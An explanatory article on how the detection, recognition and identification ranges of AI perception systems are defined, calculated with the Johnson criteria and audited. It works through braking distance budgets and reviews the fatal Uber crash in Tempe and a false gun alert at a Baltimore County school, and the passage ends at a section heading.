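# Detection range and discrimination range: how to state and audit what an AI perception system can tell apart

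## What detection, recognition and identification mean

Detection range is the distance at which a sensing system can report that an object is present. Discrimination range, usually much shorter, is the distance at which it can report what the object is. Both ideas come from military night vision. In the 1950s, engineers needed to know how far away a soldier looking through an image intensifier could find a vehicle and tell what kind it was. Makers of security cameras and drones now quote similar ranges, and many of their products use a neural network (a program trained on labelled images) instead of a human observer to make the decision.

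Suppose a product sheet reads "detects a person at 375 metres". The distance comes from a calculation in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, a review for Sandia National Laboratories (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015). The review compares two range models using a camera with 10-micron pixels, a 10-millimetre lens and a target 0.75 metres high. At 375 metres, each pixel covers 37.5 centimetres of the scene, so the target is two pixels tall. Two pixels make one light-dark pair, the minimum for detection under the Johnson criteria, a set of resolution rules from 1958.

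A buyer reading the sheet still knows very little. Sjaardema and colleagues wrote only of a "target", and a standing adult is more than twice 0.75 metres tall, so the sheet's target might be a standing adult, a crouching one or a child. The background might be a snowfield or a car park full of bollards, and the sheet doesn't state whether the system must tell a person from a deer or only from an empty scene. It also gives no probability of success, and Johnson's figures mark the point where observers succeed only half the time. It gives no count of false alarms, so a system that raised one every minute could meet the claim as written. According to Defense Advancement's *How DRI Metrics Enhance Camera Performance for Drone Based ISR Missions*, range figures for drone cameras are based only on target size, distance, lens and pixel size, and leave out lighting, atmosphere and the sensitivity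 of the sensor.

### The four levels

Engineers usually sort what an observer can tell about an object into levels. In *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets*, Self, Miller and Dixon (2005) rewrote the US Army's levels to cover people as well as tanks. Their version also works for everyday scenes, such as a camera's view of a gardener carrying a rake across the far end of a field at dusk.

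- **Detection.** Something by the hedge deserves a closer look, so the operator zooms in or switches to another sensor. For Self and colleagues that change of behaviour is what makes it a detection. Nobody has yet concluded that the thing matters.
- **Classification.** It is a human and not some other animal.
- **Recognition.** The human is carrying something long in both hands.
- **Identification.** The long thing is a rake and not a rifle.

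Self and colleagues also added a fifth level, feature identification, for telling an M16 from an AK-47 or picking one face out of a crowd.

For vehicles, the levels are nested. A T-72 is a tank and a tank is a tracked vehicle, so an observer who identifies the model correctly also gets the broader categories right. People fit this scheme less well, because an object someone is holding, such as a rake, is not a kind of human. Self and colleagues concede that deciding whether someone is a combatant takes several separate judgements about clothing, equipment and posture, weighed together with whatever else the observer knows about the situation.

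### The same words in other programmes

These terms have no fixed definitions. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) points out that John Johnson, the Army researcher behind the 1958 criteria, never defined his levels. Lucien Biberman supplied definitions in 1973, and Johnson added "classification" only in 1974, in a paper with Walter Lawson. Biberman defined recognition as discerning an object's class, such as house, truck or man. Telling the gardener from a deer is therefore recognition under his definition, though Self and colleagues would call it classification.

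From here on, "recognition" means assigning an object to its class, such as truck, tank, person or animal. This is Biberman's broader sense of the word, and the more common one. "Identification" means naming the particular member of a class, such as the vehicle model. "Discrimination" covers both, along with any other decision about what a detected object is.

Security cameras have their own vocabulary, which concerns who a person is rather than what an object is. The *CCTV Operational Requirements Manual 2009* (Cohen, Gattuso and MacLennan-Brown, 2009), written as guidance for the UK Home Office, uses the words this way.

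| Source | Detection | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biberman, as given by Donohue | An object is present | Its class: house, truck, man | As much as the observer knows: motel, pickup truck, policeman |
| Self and colleagues, for people | Something deserves a closer look | The person wears or carries something of note | What it is: rifle, rake or shovel |
| Cohen and colleagues | After an alert, whether a person is present | Whether this is someone the viewer has seen before | Who it is, beyond reasonable doubt |

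*Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of Schachter's textbook on automatic target recognition (the military name for software that finds and classifies targets), describes a programme called Dismount Identification Friend or Foe. A "dismount" is a soldier on foot. In this programme, a person counted as "identified" once the system had established that he was carrying a large weapon rather than a length of lumber or a farm tool. The system did not have to determine his name or the type of weapon. At the gate of a military base, the chapter adds, identification could mean naming the person. A reader who assumed that meaning would misread the programme's identification rate as a measure of how well the system could name people, which had not been tested.

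The terms also change meaning within a single organisation. In the Army's definitions of about 1992, identifying a vehicle required determining which side it was on. In the 2005 revision by Self and colleagues, no level requires the observer to confirm allegiance.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the main standard for planning security camera systems, ties each level to a pixel density, the number of pixels that cover one metre of the scene. The 2014 edition set 25 pixels per metre for detection and 250 for identification, according to *Understanding OODPCVS, the new image detail classification framework in IEC 62676-4:2025*, a trade article promoting the camera maker Hikvision. IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025) replaces those names with seven new ones, starting with "overview" at 20 pixels per metre. In the new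 edition, 250 pixels per metre is considered enough only to "characterise" a person, which means making out the type of person, the gait and the action. The committee therefore expects less from that pixel density than it did in 2014, although the image is no worse.

The example camera has a "detection range" of 375 metres under one convention and 40 metres under another, and both figures are calculated correctly. At 375 metres, it delivers fewer than three pixels per metre. The 2014 edition required 25 pixels per metre for detection, which the camera delivers only at 40 metres or closer.

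### Detection is a comparison too

*The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004), a report from the US Army's night-vision laboratory, argues that detection, recognition and identification are all comparisons, either between one target and another or between a target and its background. People often ask analysts at what range a given sensor can identify a Russian T-72 tank, a question the report calls "only partly formulated". In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq used T-72s. Egypt, on the American side, owned both Russian T-62s, which look much like T-72s, and American M60s, which do not. The range at which a gunner could reliably tell an Iraqi tank from an Egyptian one depended on which tanks Egypt sent. In the laboratory, too, the probability of correct identification at a given range rose when the experimenters removed three of the more confusable vehicles from a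 set of twelve without changing the sensor.

The same reasoning applies to detection, where the alternative is whatever else is in the scene. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs show two thermal images of the same hot target, in the same place and with the same contrast against its surroundings. The target is obvious in the first image, where nothing else is warm, but hard to find in the second, where other objects in the background have heated up. They write that this kind of clutter can change range by a factor of four, more than almost any feature of the sensor's design. If the 375 metres held for a bare field, the figure for a busy car park could be under 100 metres.

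Detection requires the observer to tell an object from the background, recognition to tell one class from another, and identification to tell one member of a class from the others. The boundary between detection and recognition is loose. Among the definitions of detection that Donohue collected, one requires only that an observer perceive a persistent hot spot in random noise, while another requires telling the target from confusing objects such as bushes and rocks. A warm blob on a cold hillside meets the first definition, but a person standing among bollards meets the second only if the observer can make out something of a person's shape, which is already close to recognition.

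Published detection figures can also depend on an unstated second look. In the search experiments that Vollmerhausen and Jacobs describe, an observer scans a wide view, zooms in on anything promising, and usually finds that it is not a target. Even with a good imager and plenty of targets, this typically happened three times before the observer found one. When the observer confirmed a target in the zoomed view, the experimenters credited the detection to the wide view. This is why detection appears to need so little resolution, but it also means a high rate of false alarms. A camera with a fixed lens and no operator cannot zoom in to check.

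### Box, label and score

Older target recognisers worked in two stages that testers could measure separately. The first stage picked out anything unusual in the image, and then a classifier rejected clutter and assigned a category to what remained. A neural object detector normally detects and classifies objects together. It computes how well the pixels in many candidate regions fit each class it learned in training, discards weak candidates and duplicates, and outputs a list. Each entry has a box (a rectangle around the supposed object), a label (such as "person"), and a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the network's output supports that label.

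A detector can assign only the labels it was trained on. One trained on people, cars and dogs cannot output "deer", so it will report a deer as a dog, a person or nothing. Schachter notes that scores that look like probabilities often assume that all classes are equally common and that the training images resemble the test images. If either assumption is false, reports scored 0.8 may not be correct 80% of the time.

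Suppose the detector draws a box around the gardener and labels it "dog". Whether it has detected her depends on the scoring rule. Schachter defines detection by location alone, so the reported location only has to match that of a real target in the reference data. The match may require the reported point to lie within a set distance of the true one, or the reported region to overlap the true region by a minimum amount. Under this rule the gardener counts as detected, and the wrong label is a separate recognition error. This lets a tester distinguish failures to find things from failures to name them. Many benchmarks for neural detectors instead score each class separately, so the same output counts as both a missed person and a false detection of a dog. "Detects a person at 375 metres" could therefore mean that a box lands on the person or that a box labelled "person" does, and the two can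 have very different ranges.

Tests of human observers make the same allowance one level up, at recognition. In the tests that Vollmerhausen and Jacobs describe, if a soldier mistakes a T-72 for an American Sheridan, the answer still counts as correct because both are tanks. A confusion matrix, which tabulates true classes against reported ones, records such naming errors.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

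Detection has four possible outcomes. If the gardener is in the field, the system scores a hit when it reports her and a miss when it doesn't. If there is only a fence post, reporting a person is a false alarm and reporting nothing is a correct rejection. Correct rejections are the hardest to count, because a picture of an empty field has no definite number of places where the system could have wrongly reported a person. Testers can work around this by planting confusers, which are non-targets that resemble a target, such as the post, and counting how many the system does not report.

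To sort reports in this way, a tester needs ground truth, a reference record of what was there. It may include the time, the weather and each target's position from a satellite-navigation tag. It does not show which pixels in the image belong to the target, so an analyst usually marks those by hand, and Schachter warns that the result is expert opinion and will contain errors. The analyst must decide how to treat a bush in front of the target, the target's shadow or the dust trail behind a moving vehicle. Testers can also use the reference record to excuse misses. Schachter's examples include targets that are mostly hidden, half out of the frame, impossible to make out by eye, or out of range. The out-of-range exemption matters a great deal for a range claim, because a tester who sets the limit after seeing the results can excuse every distant miss.

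The system then reports each candidate whose score is at or above a threshold. Suppose the gardener scores 0.62 and the fence post 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 reports both, giving one hit and one false alarm. A threshold of 0.6 reports only the gardener, and a threshold of 0.7 reports neither. Lowering the threshold never loses a hit, but it can add false alarms. In the extreme case, a system that declared a target at every pixel would find every target. Testers plot this tradeoff between hits and false alarms as a ROC curve.

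The threshold is harder to choose at longer distances. As the gardener walks away, she covers fewer pixels, and her score tends to fall towards the post's. A supplier can therefore lengthen a detection range without changing the camera or the network, by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms from fence posts. Schachter also cautions that nothing guarantees the same threshold will give the same performance on new images, so one that worked well in the test may not work as well in the field where the camera will hang.

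## Deciding what a safety system must be able to tell apart

Nobody can choose between the thresholds in the gardener example without knowing what a report triggers. A false alarm from the fence post matters very little if it switches on a floodlight, but a great deal if it sends an armed guard across the field. Discrimination levels and ranges also depend on the action, so the place to start when writing a specification such as "recognition at 200 metres" is what happens after the system reports.

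One way to do this is to sort everything the system could meet into objects that justify the action and objects that don't. The system must tell these two groups apart, but it doesn't need to distinguish between objects in the same group. A car should brake for the gardener, a deer or a fallen branch. If its software mistakes the gardener for a deer, the car will still brake correctly, provided the software also predicts her movements correctly, but if it mistakes her for a shadow, the car won't brake when it should. For braking, the requirement is close to plain detection, with shadows, steam and litter counted as background.

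Deciding whether to call the police to a school over a gun requires finer discrimination. After finding a person, the system must distinguish pistols and rifles from phones, umbrellas and snack bags. It must recognise a hand-sized object that the hand may half cover, which is possible only at a much shorter range than detecting the person.

Intercepting drones near an airport can be harder still. Telling a drone from a bird is recognition, but the system may also have to tell an intruder's drone from one the police are flying. If both are the same model, no camera can tell them apart by shape at any range. The specification therefore has to require another source of information, such as a radio transponder, or forbid interception based on the camera's report alone.

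The action also sets the range, because it takes time, and the object usually gets closer in the meantime.

### A distance budget for braking

The figures in this example are invented. A car is travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 mph, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is speed and *a* is deceleration, which gives 900/12, or 75 metres. Computing and brake response take half a second, and the car travels 15 metres in that time before it starts to slow. The software also requires a full second of the same label before it acts, so that one odd frame can't trigger an emergency stop. The car travels another 30 metres during that second.

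75 + 15 + 30 = 120 metres

The system must therefore start classifying the object correctly when it is at least 120 metres away, and the label must stay correct from there. If classification starts at 90 metres instead, the car covers 45 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 45 metres for a stop that needs 75. The car hits the object at √(900 − 2 × 6 × 45), or about 19 metres per second.

An earlier detection does not change that figure. If the sensor first reported the object at 375 metres, the car drove for nine and a half seconds with a detection the software could not act on. For the example camera, the relevant distance is 120 metres, where its 0.75-metre target is about six pixels tall, compared with two at 375 metres.

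The budget depends on the road surface and the car's speed. At 30 metres per second on a wet road that halves the car's deceleration, the car needs 195 metres. At 15 metres per second on a dry road it needs only about 41, but the second spent settling the label takes up more than a third of that distance instead of a quarter. If the label changes after 0.8 seconds, that second has to start again, and at 30 metres per second the car has already travelled 24 metres.

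Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, use similar reasoning to decide which of a detector's misses matter. They divide the car's speed by the deceleration the weather allows, add ten per cent, and predict where every real object will be over that period, which is 5.5 seconds for the example car. If an object would come closer than a safe distance and the system failed to report it, they treat the miss as safety-critical and base the penalty on how badly the collision would probably hurt someone. Their score would penalise the example car heavily for missing a pedestrian about to cross its lane, and much less for missing a parked van it was not going to approach.

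### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, at a distance of roughly 107 metres, and its lidar, a laser scanner, detected her 0.4 seconds later. From then on, the software kept changing its classification of her and its prediction of her path.

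| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
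| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The label was never "pedestrian".

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal set by its label. The goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the object's previous positions. At 4.2 seconds, it therefore had a "vehicle" with no previous positions, which it assumed was stationary. By 3.9 seconds it had enough positions to predict movement, but the goal for a vehicle was to continue up the road, parallel to the car. Then the label changed again. Throughout, the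 woman was walking across the road towards the car's lane.

Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough to save her. Uber's engineers had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's observed movement, and only while it continued to classify that person as a pedestrian. The classification had to be stable as well as correct, and testers can measure stability separately.

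Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the increase in braking to 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop. The radar had detected her at more than twice that distance. Based on the recorded speeds, the car's last chance to stop in time came about 2.2 seconds before the impact, when the software classified her as a "bicycle" and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 22 metres from her.

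A human driver could have braked fully, and the NTSB calculates that an attentive one could have stopped in time by braking as late as about two seconds before impact. That estimate looks cautious, because full braking would have stopped the car in about 21 metres, a distance it was covering in little more than one second. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, immediate full braking would have greatly reduced the collision speed.

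Instead, the software held off braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and had added it out of concern that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve hard unnecessarily. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, though no alert sounded when it began. When it ended, the car still couldn't stop within the limits, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

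NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber itself ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. The newer software labelled the woman a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. But Uber had made many changes at once. The newer software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer suppressed braking. The simulation shows that the sensors had recorded enough to classify her in time, but not how much of the improvement came from better labels.

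### Braking without a label

Someone could draw the opposite lesson from Tempe, that the labels were the problem. The woman and her bicycle were a solid object moving towards the car's lane. A program that ignored what she was and extended a line through her successive positions could have predicted that she would cross. Uber's system inferred the wrong goals from its labels, and each time the label changed, it lost the evidence of where she was heading.

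The distance budget also supports this argument. A car that brakes for any solid obstacle needn't spend a second classifying it, so the example car can begin braking at 90 metres and still stop in time. In practice it would need a few frames to confirm that something is there and measure its movement, but that might take much less than a second.

Carmakers already sell simpler braking systems, including the one in the Tempe car. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it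 hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But according to the NTSB, the British test organisation Thatcham Research also drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

These results show that a modest system could have done far better than Uber's, though not that it could have done so without labels. Volvo's system looks for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, and in the simulation it classified her before braking.

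*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that position matters more than common benchmarks allow. It compared several scores for object detectors with the rate at which simulated cars crashed. Mean average precision, a standard score that tests each class separately, had a correlation of 0.699 with the collision rate, and a broader driving score had a correlation of 0.806. Averaging the broader score with a measure of whether each box fully covered the object as seen from the car, and placed it no farther away than it really was, raised the correlation to 0.925. A box that puts the back of a truck two metres too far away is dangerous even if the label is right. But the combined score still counts results class by class, and the comparison did not include a car that brakes without using class labels.

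The rule "brake for anything solid" is hard to apply, and it would also stop a car for harmless objects. Steam from a manhole can reflect enough laser light to show up on a lidar as an object. Radar largely passes through steam, but it can return a strong echo from a metal drain cover that a car can safely drive over. A plastic bag is solid and can be as big as a crouching child when the wind fills it, and the car's sensors can't weigh it. A program that ignores steam, drain covers and bags but stops for children is discriminating between objects, even if it doesn't output class names.

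Braking for all of them would be simpler, but needless braking can hurt people. Suppose the example car brakes at its full 6 metres per second squared for a bag while another car is following 30 metres behind at the same speed. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. The cars collide about four seconds after the first one began to brake, with the second travelling 9 metres per second faster than the first. Real crash records seldom make the cause this clear. In Uber's records for the 18 months before Tempe, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, but NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

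After Uber removed the one-second pause, it told investigators that false alarms had not increased. At the time, it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 10 metres, so it can wait until an object is close and easy to make out. The result is therefore only weak evidence about false alarms at motorway speeds.

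Ignoring labels also fails for people who haven't moved yet. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb and a post beside her have the same track, a single fixed point. Unless the system can tell them apart, the car must slow for both or for neither.

So detection can be enough for braking when the obstacle is already in the road or heading into it, and when an unnecessary stop would do little harm. At high speed, the car may do better to brake gently on detection alone and fully only after classifying the object. Suppose the example car starts classifying at 90 metres and begins braking at 2 metres per second squared half a second later. It brakes fully once the label has settled and the brakes have responded. It then hits the object at about 15 metres per second instead of 19, with roughly a third less energy. If the object is a bag, the car has lost a little speed and the driver behind has had little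 to react to.

### The alert in Baltimore County

A gun alert must identify the object, because many people at a school are holding something and the decision to send armed officers depends on what it is.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student, Taki Allen, was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's gun-detection software, which the school district runs on thousands of security cameras, flagged him as possibly holding a gun. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 per cent, according to a lawsuit that Allen and three other students filed in November 2026. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the trigger was "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle", rather than the bag alone,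 according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet.

Two sets of reviewers then disagreed about the image. Omnilert's own staff verified it as a likely gun and forwarded it to the district within seconds. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the times after that. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer. The school's officer called the local precinct because it was after hours, and the first responding officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

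Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him, searched him and found the Doritos bag. The police department said they had acted appropriately on the information they had. They had received a report of a weapon that didn't mention that three people had already dismissed it. The inspector general found that anyone who enlarged the image on a phone, as the principal had, could easily overlook the cancellation message.

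Omnilert said its technology had worked as intended, by finding a possible gun and passing it to people to judge. Its spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, told The Banner that the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it had made it resemble a gun, and that most people would see one even after learning the truth. Allen, whom police had shown the picture, said, "It looked like a bag of chips." Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge for themselves.

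The defence is reasonable if the software's job is to find images that deserve a closer look, which is how Self and colleagues define detection. Matthews reports that the company's reviewers were already removing 96 per cent of what the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to the police. Some of the others showed replica guns or objects worth checking. Guns are also so rare in schools that even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. But an alert with this record only justifies having someone look again, not sending armed officers, even if the software gives the image a 90 per cent score.

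The defence is weaker for Omnilert's reviewers. Their task was recognition, telling a gun from other things a student might hold, and they got it wrong. The district's reviewers recognised the mistake within two minutes, but the original alert had already gone to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department. The district's procedures did not stop one of the recipients from acting on it after the cancellation. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team, who review them before involving the police. Its head of school security, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that the district had had no false positives. He presumably meant that none had got past his staff.

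Requiring a confirmed recognition before anyone calls the police would have spared Allen, but it would delay the call when the gun is real. The software can also miss a gun. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also had Omnilert. An injured student alleges in a separate lawsuit that the system was running and failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. The student also alleges that the company had not adequately disclosed how the system is limited by camera placement, lighting, distance and how much of the weapon is visible. No court has ruled on those allegations. A district choosing such a system would need to know how close to each camera a person must be before the software can tell a handgun from a snack bag, and how long its own staff take to check an alert.

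## Estimating recognition and identification range with the Johnson criteria

A school district can use simple arithmetic to make a first estimate of how close a person must come before a camera image has enough detail to tell a handgun from a snack bag. A carmaker that needs a settled label at 120 metres can use the same method. The calculation requires the size of the object, the camera's lens and pixel size, and a few numbers that John Johnson presented at a symposium at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, in October 1958.

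The symposium was about image intensifiers, tubes that brighten a dim scene for someone looking through an eyepiece. The military was developing them and needed a way to rate them. Working out how well each tube showed every vehicle from every side was slow, so Johnson looked for a simple pattern that could stand in for a tank.

### Matching a tank to a set of bars

Johnson's observers looked through an intensifier at scale models of military vehicles, with a bar chart in the same view. As Donohue describes the procedure, the experimenters moved a target away until an observer could barely detect it. They set up a pattern of dark and light bars at the same distance, with the same contrast as the target, and made the bars finer until the observer could barely make them out. Then they counted how many line pairs, or cycles (each one dark bar and one light bar), would fit across the target's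 smallest dimension. If one pair fitted, detecting that target took one cycle. They repeated this for recognition, identification, and "orientation", which meant working out which way the target was facing.

The bars let engineers apply the result to other equipment. With a poorer tube, a tank had to be closer to be recognised, but the finest visible bars were also coarser, so the number of cycles across the tank was about the same. An engineer could therefore test a new tube with a bar chart on a bench and calculate how far away a soldier would recognise a tank through it.

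Johnson used nine targets, all viewed from the side: three tanks, a half-track, a truck, a jeep, a command car, a howitzer and a standing soldier.

| Task | Average cycles, with spread | Lowest and highest of the nine | Standing soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Orientation | 1.4 ± 0.35 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Recognition | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Identification | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 5.0 to 8.0 | 8.0 |

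These counts correspond to 50% success because the observers were working at the edge of what they could see (Burgener, 2021, *A Survey and Comparison of Various Optical Performance Metrics*). With four cycles across a truck, an observer has a 50% chance of recognising it as a truck.

Johnson's figure of one cycle for detection is an average over eight pieces of military equipment and one soldier. Detecting the soldier took 1.5 cycles, which is outside the published spread, while each of the three tanks took only 0.75. The soldier is the most relevant target for a claim about detecting people, and the average understates the cycles needed to detect him.

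### From cycles to metres

To use the table for a digital camera, an engineer has to convert cycles into pixels. A pixel of width *p* behind a lens of focal length *f* covers an angle of *p*/*f* radians, so at a distance *R* it covers a width of *R* × *p*/*f*. The example camera has 10-micron pixels and a 10-millimetre lens, so each pixel covers a thousandth of a radian, or one millimetre of the scene per metre of distance.

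A cycle needs at least two pixels, one for the dark bar and one for the light bar. The number of cycles *N* across an object is therefore its size divided by the width of two pixels at that distance:

*N* = object size / (2 × pixel angle × *R*)

For the example camera and its 0.75-metre target, that is 0.75 / (2 × 0.001 × *R*), or 375/*R*. Dividing 375 by Johnson's cycle counts gives the ranges:

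- detection: 375 / 1.0 = 375 metres
- orientation: 375 / 1.4 = 268 metres
- recognition: 375 / 4.0 = 94 metres
- identification: 375 / 6.4 = 59 metres

At 94 metres the target is eight pixels tall, and at 59 metres it is nearly thirteen.

The spreads in Johnson's cycle counts carry over to the distances. The recognition range of 94 metres falls to 78 if recognition takes 0.8 more cycles, and rises to 117 if it takes 0.8 fewer. The detection range varies from 300 to 500 metres, so a data sheet that gives "375 metres" is far more precise than the experiment behind it.

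The range also depends on the size chosen for the object. Johnson measured the smallest dimension, which for a standing adult is the width, not the height. If the adult is half a metre wide, the example camera detects them at 250 metres using the average of one cycle, or at 167 metres using the soldier's 1.5 cycles. The range is now less than half of the headline figure, with the same lens and sensor.

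Two pixels per cycle is also the best case. If each bar is exactly one pixel wide and the bars line up with the pixels, the image shows clean dark and light stripes. If the bars are half a pixel out of line, every pixel covers half a dark bar and half a light one, and the image turns an even grey. Leachtenauer (2003), in *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited*, calls the equation of one cycle with two scan lines (the rows of a television picture) "only a crude approximation". In 1978 Ronald Erickson estimated that his television system needed three lines per cycle, according to Sjaardema and colleagues. At three pixels per cycle, the example camera's ranges fall by a third, to 250 metres for detection, 63 for recognition and 39 for identification.

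The cycle counts in the table also vary between users. Johnson's 1974 paper with Walter Lawson reduced recognition from four cycles to three, which would increase the example camera's recognition range from 94 metres to 125. *Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2018), which applies the criteria to images from drones, lists 8.0 cycles for identification instead of 6.4. That would reduce the camera's identification range from 59 metres to 47. A buyer comparing two products needs to know which version of the table each maker used.

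### The odds at other distances

An even chance is too low for most safety decisions. The Army's researchers later fitted a curve that gives the probability of success, *P*, at any number of cycles:

*P* = *x*^*E* / (1 + *x*^*E*), where *x* = *N*/*N*50 and *E* = 2.7 + 0.7*x*

*N*50, taken from the table, is the number of cycles for 50% success. When the object has that many cycles across it, *x* is 1 and *P* is one half. *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) uses the same curve to predict recognition through a thermal camera.

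At the headline distance of 375 metres, the example camera puts one cycle across its target, and an observer detects the target half the time. Recognition needs four cycles, so *x* is 0.25 and *E* is 2.875. Raising 0.25 to the power 2.875 gives 0.0186, and *P*, the probability of recognition, is about 2%. For identification, *x* is 1/6.4 and *P* is about 0.5%.

According to Leachtenauer, 90% success takes 1.75 times as many cycles as 50% success. Identification at 90% success therefore takes 11.2 cycles, which the example camera provides at about 33 metres.

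| Task | Range for 50% success | Range for 90% success | Success at 375 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 375 m | 214 m | 50% |
| Orientation | 268 m | 153 m | 25% |
| Recognition | 94 m | 54 m | 2% |
| Identification | 59 m | 33 m | 0.5% |

The car in the braking example needed a correct label from 120 metres onwards. At that distance the camera puts just over three cycles across the target, and the curve gives a 31% chance of recognition. To reach 90%, the designers would need seven cycles, which requires a lens of about 22 millimetres instead of 10. That lens would more than halve the width of the scene the camera covers, and the car might miss someone stepping off the kerb to one side.

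The low percentages are less reliable than the 50% points. Leachtenauer notes that other researchers have used a fixed exponent of 1.73 or 3.73 in place of *E*. With 1.73, the chance of recognition at 375 metres rises from 2% to 8%. Achieving 90% success then requires 3.56 times as many cycles as 50% success, which reduces the range for reliable identification from 33 metres to 16. All the versions agree at *x* = 1, where the formula sets the probability to 50%, but they differ above and below that point.

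The curve also doesn't account for guessing: it falls to zero as the number of cycles does, but an observer who has to choose between "truck" and "tank" will guess right about half the time. A score of 50% on a two-choice test is therefore no evidence that the observer could see anything, and it is not directly comparable to the 50% on Johnson's curve.

### What a count of cycles leaves out

The formula does not include light level, so it gives the example camera the same 375 metres at noon and at midnight. Johnson's original method accounted for contrast by using bars with the same contrast as the target. If the target was faint, the observer could see only coarse bars. Counting pixels omits this step and assumes that the camera shows its finest detail in all conditions.

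Vollmerhausen and Jacobs write that even the full method using Johnson's criteria tends to overestimate range for grainy images, because an observer needs more cycles when the image is limited by noise than when it is limited by blur. A security camera produces such images when it raises its gain at night.

Pixel counting can also err on the pessimistic side. Burgener modelled three infrared and three visible-light cameras in bright sun and clear air, and compared pixel counting with a fuller calculation of the finest bars an observer could see at the target's contrast. Pixel counting usually gave fewer cycles and a lower chance of success, so a designer who relied on it might buy a more complex and expensive camera than the job required. Because Burgener compared two calculations, the result doesn't show which was closer to what real observers can do, but it does show that a pixel count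 is not reliably cautious.

Clutter can help or hinder observers in ways that the target's size does not predict. Johnson's 1958 paper did not describe the backgrounds. In a 1970 experiment that Sjaardema and colleagues summarise, observers did about 20% better at finding vehicles against foliage than against sand. In other studies, detection required five times as many cycles in a cluttered scene as in a plain one.

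Viewing angle is a particular problem for long objects. Johnson and Lawson found that recognizing a model battleship took about three cycles from the side and 5.5 from the front, although Donohue notes that they relied on a single observer and few trials. A view from above can be harder still, which matters for drones. Leachtenauer describes a study in which observers needed 30 scan lines (roughly 15 cycles) across a tank to identify it from directly overhead, and at least 45 (roughly 22 cycles) across trucks and engineering equipment. Observers can identify a vehicle from the side by its outline, but most vehicles look rectangular from above, so observers have to make out hatches and other details inside the outline.

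### The detail that tells two things apart

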